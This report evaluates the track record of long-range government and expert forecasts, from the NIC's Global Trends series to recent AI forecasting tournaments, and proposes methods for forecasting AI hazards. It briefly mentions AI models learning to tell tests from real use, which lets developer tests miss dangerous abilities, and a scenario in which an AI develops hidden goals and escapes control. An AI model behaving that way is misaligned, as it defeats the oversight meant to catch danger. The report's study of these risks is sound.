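In 2000, the NIC tried to correct three faults in its reports. It announced that it had added the US role, given more weight to non-state groups and examined how the forces interact. Among other criticisms, reviewers who read the results before the 2012 edition asked for better treatment of all three.

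Staff turnover may be one reason. In his five years as chairman, Kojm helped hire 21 national intelligence officers, the NIC's senior analysts, and only four officers were there both before he arrived and after he left. He thought three to four years was the ideal stay. Since a new edition came out about every four years, an officer who stayed that long would usually work on just one. Mathew Burrows was an exception. He led the writing of three editions in a row before leaving the government in 2013.

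Kojm also describes a correction with a measurable target. Officials had told him that National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most authoritative classified assessments, were too long to read. He ordered a short survey, which found that their average length had grown from 36 pages in 2006 to 68 in 2009. He then limited the analysis to 20 pages, plus three pages of key judgments. The NIC's published reviews of Global Trends contain no comparable figure, such as the share of the reports' growth projections that turned out too low.

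## How other long-range forecasts have scored

By the earlier count, the NIC was right on eight of twelve claims in Global Trends 2010 and only narrowly beat a forecast of no change. Whether that is a poor record depends on how well others forecast that far ahead. In 2012 Horowitz and Tetlock doubted that anyone could beat chance by much. Almost nobody had checked, because checking requires forecasters who write down probabilities and a researcher willing to wait decades to score them.

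### Forecasts that waited 25 years

As a sideline to a larger study of expert judgment, Tetlock collected forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about events up to 25 years away. The last one fell due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

In both years, the forecasters estimated how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession, war or negotiation. They spent only about an hour on the nuclear questions. Fifteen of the 47 counted as nuclear specialists and nine as border specialists, based on their own accounts of their careers and writings.

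The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better. The no-change forecast puts the chance of every event at zero, so its score is the share of events that happened.

| Question | Years ahead | No change | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
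| Border changes | 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes | 10 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border changes | 25 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both groups beat the no-change forecast at 10 and 25 years. They also beat a tougher baseline that used the true rate of change for each period, which nobody could have known in advance. So at least some long-range political forecasting is possible. Accuracy fell over longer horizons, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

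Specialists did better than generalists only on nuclear weapons. Looking 25 years ahead, they gave the countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea) an average 72 percent chance of doing so, and the other countries 9 percent. The generalists gave 52 and 13 percent. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did in 2006. The NIC published its forecast of North Korea's transformation in 1997 too.

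The specialists' knowledge gave them no advantage on the questions about borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has comparable principles for predicting when a country will break up. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the difference between the two sets of questions. Averaging people's forecasts helped on both sets, most of all at 25 years. This supports Treverton's advice to ask experts separately and then combine their answers.

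The study has obvious limits, which its authors discuss at length. The groups were small, and the researchers picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance. The years it covered were also fairly calm, and a surprise could have reversed some of the results. For example, the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent, while the generalists put it at 13 percent. The specialists scored better because no war happened, and would have scored worse if one had.

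For dangers of that kind, the paper recommends a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Suppose a catastrophe occurs after one forecaster gave it a 1 percent chance and another gave it 10 percent. Their Brier scores are close, at 0.98 and 0.81, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3, so the first forecaster's is twice as bad.

### How sure officials are

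Tetlock's forecasters were volunteers with no policy to defend. Jeffrey Friedman, who co-wrote the 2014 article on scoring intelligence, tested people who work in government. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, at four defence colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States. Participants each estimated how likely it was that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, making 63,130 judgments in total. Most statements concerned the present, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

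Statements that the officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most would have done better by answering 50 percent to everything. They gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge to their scores. By the study's calculation, 96 percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

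Officials were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time. Spending two minutes reading about earlier groups' overconfidence helped a little. Those who did so had an average score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better).

The officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whatever statement they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that Islamic State had killed more. The two groups' average answers should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110 percent. He thinks this tendency may help explain why analysts overrate the chance that the status quo will change, as the NIC did when it called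 a unified Korea likely by 2025.

Written intelligence gets much more review than these quick survey answers did. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Middle East analysts at a Canadian intelligence office, which found that the forecasts were underconfident. Another study found that 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates were overconfident at first but improved over time. Review and practice may therefore correct overconfidence, or even overcorrect it. In Friedman's own survey, overconfidence was worse on forecasts than on other questions, though the forecasts may also have been harder.

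### Six causes of error

The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), the European Union's foreign policy research agency, approached the subject from the other end. In *What we got wrong*, it collected predictions that had failed and asked why. It found six causes:

- assuming that tomorrow will be much like today
- extending one trend in a straight line
- assuming that a new thing must drive out the old one
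- letting fear or hope shape the forecast
- lacking knowledge, or not looking for it
- a change of policy, sometimes in response to the warning itself

One of EUISS's examples is a 2012 European Union report, which expected the spread of human rights to make the use of force less legitimate. EUISS calls this a future that the report's writers wished to see. It also blames the NIC's misjudgment of Russia in 2000 on the mood of the 1990s, too much attention to Russia's economy, and the loss of Russia experts in the US government after the Cold War. The last cause is useful to know because a government can check how many experts it has before it publishes a forecast.

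The first cause on the list is the opposite of the error that Friedman suspects. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because people can overrate a change that someone suggests to them and still overlook changes that nobody mentions. But the EUISS study can't show which error is more common, because it covered only failed forecasts. It left out successes and events that nobody predicted, such as the Arab uprisings.

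EUISS itself also forecast that computer translation "will always require input from a human translator", and attributed the opposite prediction to wishful thinking. Millions of people now read machine translations produced without such input.

### How the rule changes the score for technology

The most relevant audit of technology forecasts is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two senior scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory. It assesses 81 statements about ground warfare in about 2020, taken from five sources from the 1990s. Only one source was a government project, the Army After Next study. The others were a think tank report, a book, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer.

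A statement counted as true if somebody, anywhere in the world, had built the system and had qualified it in tests, put it on sale, or used it in the field, even experimentally. Ten Army scientists judged the statements and gave partial credit when a forecast was half right. The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for statements about sensing, computing, communications and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles.

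That rule is generous, because a single tested system is enough, even if no army bought it. But Kott and Perconti also made the test stricter by removing the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". A perfect score was impossible because some forecasts on the list contradict each other, such as one that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft and one that no aircraft would carry laser weapons. Kott and Perconti did not assess which technologies the forecasters missed, though they regard such omissions as just as serious a failure.

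Long-range forecasts score much lower under a stricter rule. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as successful only if the event missed the predicted year by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed only if the event happened between 2014 and 2026. Only 14 percent of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead met this test.

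The choice of scoring rule can decide whether a forecast counts as correct. The NIC's forecast that China would have the second-largest economy came true 15 years early, so it passes if the event only had to happen by the target year, but fails under the 30 percent rule.

Kott and Perconti also cite a review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. The reviewer attributed this to steady trends in computing power and costs that were already under way in 1967. This suggests AI should be one of the easier technologies to forecast.

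### Forecasts of AI progress

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

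Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
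| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Green hydrogen also cost much more than either group expected. Telling forecasters to assume that technology moves faster than they think would have improved their AI forecasts but made their climate technology forecasts worse.

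Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat either a forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median didn't beat the trend forecast. Accuracy on these questions had almost no relation to people's views of long-term risk, which is the most worrying result for anyone planning for AI hazards. It means officials can't yet settle an argument about catastrophe by checking who did better on the short-term questions.

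Forecasts for a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on a test of AI research tasks and on one of very hard mathematics. It was too high on a software test (88 percent forecast, 81 actual) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62 percent forecast, 82 actual). They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They underestimated this growth even though they followed AI closely and half of them expected machines to match people at every task by 2030.

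The survey also included questions that come close to forecasts of AI hazards, asking whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. Three of these questions produced an answer. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50 percent each time. The largest error was on weapons, the deadliest of the three hazards. Three questions are too few to prove much, however, and the outcome depended on a company's judgment of its own products.

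The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the survey of April and May 2026. One question was about the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model completes 80 percent of the time, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours, so most of the expected rise had already happened.

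The panel's long-range forecasts are much more cautious than the AI Futures Project's forecast of automated AI researchers in 2027. The panel's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree by 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. The two forecasts describe different events, but an official would plan very differently depending on which one they used.

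Experts' forecasts for artificial general intelligence have also moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 to 2047 by 2023. The review leaves open whether the researchers had learned from recent progress or were following an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 median fits both explanations, since 2047 was then 24 years away.

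### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts about as well as skilled people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The benchmark's human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on some extrapolation. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a direct contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, in which ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points a question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points a year earlier.

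The questions in these contests run for weeks or months. No AI forecaster has a 15-year record, and researchers can't easily create one by testing current models on questions from 1997, because the models have learned the answers from their training text.

### Which comparisons with Global Trends are fair

| Study | Horizon | Type of question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock and colleagues | 5 to 25 years | New nuclear powers and border changes | Brier score | 0.05 to 0.15 at 25 years, against 0.12 to 0.23 for no change |
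| Friedman | Mostly the present | Facts about world affairs, and some forecasts | Calibration and Brier score | "90 percent" meant 57 percent; average score 0.280 |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 years | Whether a military technology would exist | Share correct, with partial credit | 0.76 |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | When a technology would arrive | Share close to the predicted year | 14 percent |
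| EUISS | A few years to a century | Failed predictions of all kinds | None | Six causes, no error rate |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 tournament | Up to 3 years | AI test results | Probability given to what happened | 9.7 percent (superforecasters), 24.6 percent (specialists) |
| Epoch AI | 1 year | AI test scores, risk ratings and revenue | Median against outcome | Close on most tests; revenue about half the true figure |
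| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | 8 months to 2100 | AI abilities and effects | Median against outcome | Most of the rise forecast for 2026 came within three weeks |
| Wilson | Months | Current events | Points against professionals | A tie |

The fairest comparison is with Kott and Perconti's Army audit, because both it and the Global Trends count mainly measure whether a technology existed. Eight of the ten Global Trends technologies scored earlier worked by their target year, close to the audit's 0.76. The NIC was about as good at forecasting which technologies would exist as other forecasters of its time. The audit deliberately ignored adoption, so it offers no comparison for the NIC's lower score, three out of ten, on how far technologies spread.

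Tetlock's raw scores can't be fairly compared with the 0.30 for Global Trends 2010, because his questions were easier. At 25 years, nothing had changed in 88 percent of his nuclear cases and 77 percent of his border cases, while a forecast of no change was wrong on five of the eleven Global Trends claims that had a clear baseline. A fairer comparison is how much better each forecaster did than someone who always predicts no change. This report's own calculation assumes that the no-change forecaster is 90 percent confident every time. On those eleven claims, the NIC's score is 14 percent better than that forecaster's. At 25 years, Tetlock's forecasters did about 20 percent better than no change on borders. On nuclear weapons, the generalists did about 25 percent better and the specialists about 50 percent.

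The NIC ranks last, but with only eleven claims the ranking means little. Counting the Palestinian Authority of 2010 as a state would raise the NIC's margin from 14 to 44 percent.

The comparison with Friedman's officials is looser, because they answered in seconds and the NIC had months. Still, of the ten claims in the 1997 table that the NIC stated without qualification, six were right, which is close to the 57 percent that his officials got right when they were 90 percent sure.

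The forecasts in the AI tournaments covered three years at most, so their scores can't show how accurate a 19-year forecast should be. But the forecasts do show what well-informed people expected at about the time of Global Trends 2040. More than a year after the NIC published it, the superforecasters gave AI a 2 percent chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by mid-2025. The NIC's failure to foresee the pace of AI was therefore ordinary, and hiring better forecasters might not have prevented it.

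## Using the record to plan and judge government foresight on AI hazards

With Global Trends cancelled, officials and AI developers need another way to work out which hazards to track. This takes six steps: list the hazards, estimate how likely each one is, estimate when it could arrive, trace its consequences, choose warning signs, and set review dates. The National Intelligence Council (NIC) did some of these much better than others, so its record suggests which steps are likely to be difficult.

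### Listing hazards and estimating their likelihood

The NIC was good at naming dangers. It mentioned an attack on American soil, a deep US downturn and a coronavirus pandemic before each one happened. It often got such ideas from specialists. Its worst omission on AI was the idea that AI might speed up its own development, which specialists had published decades earlier. A planner should therefore start by collecting published warnings, including far-fetched ones, and write down a reason for leaving any out.

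*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides a starting list of eight risks: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and damage to people's ability to make their own choices. The report reviews the evidence on advanced AI, with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The previous year's edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, so anyone who copies the new list will leave those subjects out.

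A list of AI hazards has failed if AI causes serious harm that no entry describes. Vague entries can hide such a failure, since an entry like "AI malfunctions" covers almost any accident. One check is to have two people separately sort last year's incidents under the entries. If they often disagree, the entries are too vague to track.

The NIC seldom gave probabilities, and its unhedged statements about 2010 scored worse than answering 50 percent every time. Forecasters have also badly underestimated AI. Any probability for an AI hazard will therefore be rough, but a planner can correct a rough number later, and can't do that with a statement that something "could" happen. Asking several people separately and averaging their answers should help, as it did when Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made up to 25 years ahead.

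Forecasts of rare disasters are the hardest to check. If an agency gives a catastrophe a 1 percent chance this year and it doesn't happen, nobody learns much about whether the estimate was right. A forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* finds midrange questions about quantities more useful than yes-or-no questions about rare events. An agency could forecast smaller incidents that would probably come before a catastrophe.

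Suppose an agency gives each of 20 unrelated incidents a 20 percent chance, and nine of them happen. If those estimates were right, nine or more would happen only about 1 percent of the time, so the agency is probably underestimating the danger. But AI incidents are often related, because one unexpectedly capable model could cause several at once, and nine incidents would then be weaker evidence that the agency underestimates the danger.

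### Timing and consequences

The NIC was much worse at predicting dates. China's economy became the world's second largest 15 years earlier than forecast, cheap satellite internet arrived about five years later than forecast, and the predicted transformation of North Korea never happened. Moving every predicted date earlier or later would not have corrected all three errors.

Forecasts of AI hazards are more useful when they separate the date when an AI system can do something harmful from the date when many people use it. The NIC's technology forecasts were more accurate about whether a technology would work than about how widely it would spread. Mass unemployment depends on wide use, because thousands of companies would have to change how they work, but a serious cyberattack needs only one capable group. A planner who expects slow adoption may be right about the timing of job losses but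 prepare far too late for cyberattacks.

For each hazard, the planner can write down the dates by which it has a 10 percent and a 50 percent chance of arriving. If many more than one in ten hazards arrive before their 10 percent dates, the estimated dates are too late.

A forecast based on a sensible trend can still be too slow. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems could complete software tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, with an 80 percent success rate, and that this task length had been doubling about every seven months. They wrote that if the trend continued, systems could handle tasks of several hours by 2027. At that rate, the task length would take about 18 months to grow from 30 minutes to 3.1 hours. METR, which runs these tests, reported that a model had reached 3.1 hours in spring 2026, about six months after the report's cut-off for evidence.

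The NIC was also weak at tracing consequences. It foresaw that a pandemic would disrupt travel and trade, but not the long lockdowns or the fights over masks. GPPi's *Foresight Myths, Debunked*, a defence of foresight from a Berlin think tank, argues that planners need to judge how people will react to an event as well as estimate its probability, for example whether the Afghan army would stop the Taliban.

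For AI, a planner can write the consequences of an event as a chain and give each link a probability. Suppose hackers use AI to break into a bank. The planner might think each of the next three events has a 70 percent chance of following the one before it: customers rush to withdraw their money, the panic spreads to other banks, and the government restricts the most capable models. The chance of all three is only 34 percent, which is easy to forget when reading a vivid story. This step has failed if none of the chains included the reaction that matters most.

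### Warning signs and review dates

In 2021 the NIC listed "runaway AI" as a threat without saying what to watch for. A good warning sign is something people already measure that appears early enough to act on, with a threshold and a response set in advance. For example, a developer could decide beforehand to delay releasing any model that completes a particular simulated cyberattack without help.

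The action matters because officials often ignore warnings, as they did with the NIC's 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia. *Forecasting in Policymaking*, by the US foreign policy think tank fp21, cites a study which found that policymakers essentially ignored the forecasts from two tournaments, one of them run by the director of national intelligence. GPPi describes research by Christoph Meyer and colleagues at King's College London, who found that warnings work better when decision-makers trust the person giving them and hear concrete options for prevention.

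Warning signs can fail in three ways: harm arrives before any threshold is crossed, thresholds are crossed repeatedly and no harm follows, or a sign gives correct warning and nobody acts. An agency should record all three kinds of failure. If it records only the harms it missed, it will keep adding new signs, even if the problem is that nobody responds to the old ones.

The NIC published an edition about every four years and had to relearn some lessons. A review every six months would be more sensible for AI, with an extra one whenever a threshold is crossed. People who didn't write the estimates should score them, and the old estimates should stay visible.

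Reviewers should also check whether the revisions keep going in the same direction. If an agency moves its forecast date for a hazard earlier at five reviews in a row, it was probably changing its mind too slowly. If revisions were equally likely to go either way, that would happen only about 3 percent of the time.

### Where AI is harder to forecast, and where it is easier

Forecasters have few past cases from which to calculate a rate for AI disasters. In 2008 they could count three influenza pandemics since 1900, but there has been no AI disaster on that scale. When an event has never happened, a standard rule puts the upper limit on its yearly rate at about three divided by the number of years observed. Counting from the release of ChatGPT four years ago, that limit is 0.75 a year, which means a chance of up to 53 percent of at least one such disaster in the next year. A range from 0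 to 53 percent is too wide to be useful for planning, and even this calculation is doubtful because today's systems are so different from those of 2022.

Developers also hold much of the evidence. The NIC could get population figures from UN tables, but the company that made a new AI model usually has the best information about it. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to withhold important information. They add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a developer's own tests could miss a dangerous ability.

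GPPi calls Global Trends a public communication tool and suspects that governments, too, keep their best work on the future to themselves. If so, the NIC's public record understates what the US government knew, but GPPi gives no evidence for this.

AI also changes too quickly for a report every four years. If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every seven months, it would grow more than a hundredfold between editions. Recent growth has been faster. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, cites METR figures for the length of task that models complete about half the time. This length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. When Bengio and colleagues published their report that same February, its figure of about 2.5 hours was already about five times too low because they had stopped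 collecting evidence in December.

Finally, the government's own choices affect the outcomes being forecast. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at first, so that its capabilities could be assessed. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of concerns about their cyber capabilities. If somebody had forecast a wave of AI cyberattacks that summer and none came, it would be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the restrictions worked.

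A partial solution is to write two forecasts, one assuming the government restricts access and one assuming it doesn't. This doubles the work, and only one of the two can be scored, as with the NIC's conditional claim about Spain's population. But the difference between them shows what the forecaster thinks the restriction will achieve, which is what an official most needs to know.

In other ways, AI is easier to forecast than world politics. Governments can measure what AI systems can do. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 advanced systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. There was no comparable way to test the stability of North Korea's government. Forecasts about AI can also be checked sooner. An agency that reviews its forecasts every six months gets eight rounds of feedback in the time the NIC took to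 produce one edition.

But these tests measure ability, not harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model can score 90 percent on a programming test and still be unable to build working software. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their views about long-term risk. Quick feedback will probably improve forecasts of models' abilities well before it improves forecasts of how people will use them.

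### Rewriting a sentence from Global Trends 2040

The National Intelligence Council wrote in 2021 that widespread adoption of AI, particularly in warfare, "increases the risk of intentional misuse or unintended engagement or escalation". ("Engagement" here means firing on a target.) The warning is reasonable, but nobody can score it, because it includes no date or estimate of the increase. Unintended engagements also happened long before modern AI. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that their computers had misclassified as missiles, killing three airmen.

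The sentence names three dangers, so it can be split into three claims. The probabilities below illustrate the format and are not real estimates.

| Danger | Claim, with date | Probability (illustrative) | Resolution rule | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | By 31 December 2028, a cyberattack carried out mostly by AI cuts off power, water or hospital care for at least 10,000 people for a day | 20% | At least two governments state publicly that AI did most of the work | A government tester reports that a model took over a realistic copy of an industrial network without human help |
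| Unintended engagement | By 31 December 2030, a weapon that chose its own target kills a civilian or friendly soldier by mistake | 40% | A published inquiry, by the country that used the weapon or by a UN body, finds that nobody approved the target | An army starts using weapons that can pick new targets after losing contact with their operators |
| Escalation | By 31 December 2035, an AI system's error leads two nuclear-armed states into fighting that kills at least 100 people | 2% | A published inquiry, by either state or by a UN body, names the error as a main cause | Either state shortens the time officers have to check an AI system's advice |

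The probability of the second claim depends partly on its resolution rule, because armies seldom publish embarrassing inquiries. A forecaster might put the chance of such a death at 80 percent and the chance that a finding is then published at only 50 percent, which gives the claim a 40 percent probability. The claim may therefore fail because of military secrecy even if such a death occurs.

A logarithmic score works better than a Brier score for the third claim, as it does for other rare catastrophes. But the warning sign is more useful than either, because an official can check it every year.

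The rewritten claims leave out some of what the NIC meant. None covers, for instance, an AI error that leads a state to attack a neighbour without nuclear weapons. A planner should keep the original sentence as a heading and treat the claims as examples of what it covers.

### What official foresight on AI does now

The table compares four current approaches. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of rules for companies that make advanced models. In its risk-identification step, companies decide which dangers to assess. Integrated strategic forecasting, a method from RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus, links scenarios to forecasts.

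| Approach | Probabilities | Dates | Review of its own past claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) | Yes, for some capabilities | Yes, mostly 2027 to 2030 | A brief general check |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* (GO-Science) | No | 2030, with some turning points in 2028 and 2029 | Lists changes but scores nothing |
| EU code, risk-identification step | Not at this step | Not at this step | Not at this step |
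| RAND and Metaculus method | Yes | Yes | Yes, as questions resolve |

Bengio and colleagues include one forecast on the hazard that the NIC never addressed. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. For the overall course of AI to 2030, the report uses four OECD scenarios, ranging from stalled progress to systems that match or exceed people at most mental tasks. The report calls all four plausible and doesn't say which is most likely.

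The International AI Safety Report gives little detail on how its previous edition held up. Bengio and colleagues wrote that developments had "largely remained consistent" with the rapid progress outlined in 2025, but this doesn't show which claims failed. The series does come out more often than Global Trends did. Its *First key update* (2025) appeared nine months after the first full report.

GO-Science says that its five scenarios are not predictions and that their likelihood is outside the scope of its work. But its first key finding is that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". The NIC also disclaimed prediction in 2008 and then made forecasts.

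GO-Science wrote an earlier set of scenarios in 2023 and published it in April 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. An annex to the new edition explains what changed. For example, "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because GO-Science now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. The explanation is useful, but the annex doesn't identify the 2023 statements that events had overtaken. It also says the score for access to AI in "Slow Burn" is now 2 out of 5, while the scenario itself gives 3.

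Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks and write scenarios for each one they identify. They then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, in words if they prefer. The code also asks them to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk.

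Companies must reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year, but the code doesn't require them to score the previous year's estimates. Adding that requirement would take little extra work. The investor Nathan Benaich already does something similar for the industry as a whole, making predictions each year and later grading them (*The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich, 2026).

The RAND and Metaculus method comes closest to the six steps. A team and the officials who will use its results agree on the subject. The team then writes scenarios and breaks each into drivers and observable signals. It turns the signals into questions that will have clear answers, and keeps those whose answers could do most to change a decision. Forecasters give probabilities, which the team feeds back into the scenarios. When a question resolves surprisingly, the team reexamines its assumptions. It then briefs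 policymakers, ideally when they are making plans.

The hardest part is judging from the questions which scenario is unfolding, because one signal can fit several. Suppose a planner thinks "Slow Burn" is four times as likely as "Take-Off", the GO-Science scenario in which AI overtakes human experts and escapes control. A certain jump in test results has an 80 percent chance of occurring in "Take-Off" and 40 percent in "Slow Burn". If the jump occurs, "Slow Burn" is still twice as likely as "Take-Off", though an excited reader might conclude that "Take-Off" had begun.

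The method is too new to have a long record, but it should be easy for intelligence agencies to try. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* argues that forecasting can work within the methods analysts already use, including scenario planning.

### Whether AI policy should rely on scenarios

*The rise of the futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) criticises officials who use fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI. Scenario writers often ask what is possible and how bad it would be, rather than how probable it is. This avoids some mistakes people make with probabilities but introduces others. Readers can fix on one story, accept its hidden assumptions, or give too much weight to exotic and frightening details. Montgomery and Nelson would still use scenarios if writers consult experts, include existing threats and acknowledge ideas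 taken from fiction.

GO-Science's "Take-Off" scenario combines four developments without helping readers judge how likely they are to occur together. AI surpasses experts at nearly everything, the leading system develops hidden goals, the United States and China race each other, and people in charge dismiss the warnings. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. But a race would make people more likely to dismiss warnings, so the developments are not independent and the real figure could be higher.

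Leaving out probabilities also doesn't stop people from making their own judgments. When the UK's health department adapted the five scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and dropped the two in which progress slows. The department considered the other three the most relevant for testing its policies, which may be right, but the exercise can't show what would happen to a plan that depends on advanced AI if progress slowed.

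Singapore's government, which has long used scenarios, found that they had not helped it anticipate the September 2001 attacks or SARS. Its officials also worried that relying too heavily on scenarios would lead people to expect events to unfold as written.

Defenders of scenarios reply that forecasters can answer only questions somebody thinks to ask, while a scenario may reveal a hazard nobody would have thought to forecast. GO-Science argues that scenarios are meant for situations where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. GPPi adds that seeing a future described in detail can quickly change people's sense of what is plausible.

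The Global Trends record gives this reply some support. In the NIC's 2012 pandemic story, governments blocked Twitter, a detail that few people would have put in a list of forecasting questions. But scenarios explore only what their writers decide to vary. The NIC built its five scenarios for 2040 around political choices, so none of them depended on how capable AI became.

GO-Science's scenarios included AI that automates AI research and AI with hidden goals. Specialists had been writing about both for years, so the scenarios introduced known hazards to new readers, much as the NIC had done with pandemics. That is worth doing, but it doesn't show that scenarios can discover new hazards. A government could test whether they do by having each scenario workshop record any hazard not already on the government's list, then checking a few years later how many had appeared. Until somebody does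 this, scenarios are most useful for listing hazards and tracing their consequences, and planners still need numerical forecasts to decide which hazards to prepare for first.
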